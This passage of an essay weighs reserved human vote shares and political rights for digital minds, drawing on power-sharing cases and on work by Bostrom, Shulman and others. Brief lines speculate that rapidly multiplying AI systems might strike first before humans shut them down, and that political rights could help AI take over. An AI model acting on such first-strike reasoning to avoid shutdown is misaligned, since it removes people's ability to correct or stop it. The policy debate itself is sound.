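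Recalculating shares after each population count, as South Tyrol does, would not protect humans either, and it would require updates that a fixed share does not. An AI population that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so a count every ten years would be useless, and frequent counts would only track the human share as it shrank.

Rapid growth could also lead to an early fight. Differences in birth rates usually change group sizes too slowly to make a declining group strike first, but AI systems might grow in number and ability fast enough to do so. Humans would then have a reason to shut the systems down while they still could, and the systems would have a reason to act first. Unlike Lebanon's Christians, humans would at first have the advantage of deciding how quickly the other group grew.

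Deadlock would probably do more harm as well. If digital minds thought 1,000 times faster than humans, the 613 days it took to form a government in Brussels would seem to them like nearly 1,700 years.

The effects of a deadlock depend on the law already in force. If the law lets companies build data centres freely, a human veto over new laws cannot stop them, and digital members could use their own veto to block any new limit. Humans would be better protected if permission to build expired every year unless both groups renewed it, because a deadlock would then halt construction. Turkish Cypriots had similar leverage over expiring tax laws, but President Makarios had the taxes collected anyway, so an expiry date helps only if someone enforces it.

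Humans could also avoid delay by letting an AI system use their veto for them, but they would then hold the veto in name only.

### Whether the privilege would be fair

The Strasbourg rulings against Bosnia protect humans and concern the right to stand for office, so they do not decide whether a human's vote may outweigh an AI system's. But the court reasoned that Bosnia could share power without a total ban on other candidates. Under that reasoning, humans would have to show that a real danger exists and that no less discriminatory rule would prevent it. The danger that AI systems could gain votes by being copied would not fade with time, as the danger of renewed war may. Humans would find it harder to explain why they needed reserved votes if limiting copying, or making copies share one vote, would work as well.

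Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two minds have equal moral status if they work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. A second principle extends this to minds that differ only in how they came into existence. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the name "substrate non-discrimination" is misleading, because someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny AI systems any rights.

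Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. The same post compares a higher basic income for humans to disability benefits, which few people consider unfair to those who do not need them. The comparison is a good argument for unequal income but not for unequal political power, because disabled citizens do not receive extra votes.

Bostrom and Shulman offer an argument that does apply to votes. A state might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than otherwise similar minds, so that nobody has a reason to make them. The rule is hard to dismiss as prejudice, because it could also apply to humans if they could copy themselves. But the argument justifies only measures against copying. If the 800 billion digital minds were all distinct individuals, it would not justify giving 8 billion humans half of the votes.

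Protecting the people who were there first would justify more, because that reason applies however the newcomers multiply. But white Rhodesians also argued for protection as an established minority, and their seats helped preserve an unjust advantage. Humans would have a stronger case in one respect, because a majority vote on welfare or property could leave them without enough to survive. This risk supports a guaranteed income, and perhaps a veto over changes to it, more clearly than it supports giving humans half of all power.

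Another defence relies on moral uncertainty. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, expect disputes over whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve, and want society to handle them through continuing public deliberation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts, whose median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind was created, 60 per cent of citizens would believe digital minds existed. The experts expected only 30 per cent to support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm.

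Uncertainty about whether digital minds are persons is, by itself, a weak argument for giving humans a half share. Suppose a state reduced each digital mind's vote to match the probability that it was a person. At a probability of 10 per cent, 800 billion digital minds would have the equivalent of 80 billion votes, and 8 billion humans would have 9 per cent of the total. Humans would have half only if the probability were 1 per cent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would object to any scheme that made political rights depend on consciousness. They argue that ranking persons by their degree of sentience would create a caste system.

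Giving digital minds no vote might wrong them too. Bradley and Saad argue that a mind like Emma would have a significant interest in helping to shape the rules she lived under. A fixed human share would be easier to defend than complete exclusion, because it would leave digital minds some seats.

All of these arguments assume that votes are what's worth dividing, but human political rights may suit digital minds badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very many human rights make no sense for them, and that some could help AI systems take over by giving them more legitimate power. It argues that the case is better for rights against interference, such as the right to own property or to sue a human for harm. It also suggests requiring developers to make any sentient systems able to refuse tasks for good reasons and to say that they want to leave their situation.

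Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find a related difficulty in Rawls's method for choosing fair rules, which asks people to imagine not knowing what position they will occupy in society. Humans may be unable to imagine the position of an artificial person, which might have no inner life. Evolution gave humans needs that a bad government can frustrate and a vote can help protect. An AI system's wants would come from its training. A system trained to campaign for a candidate might care a lot about being able to speak and very little about who governed, so neither equal votes nor a fixed share of seats would give it much of what it wanted.
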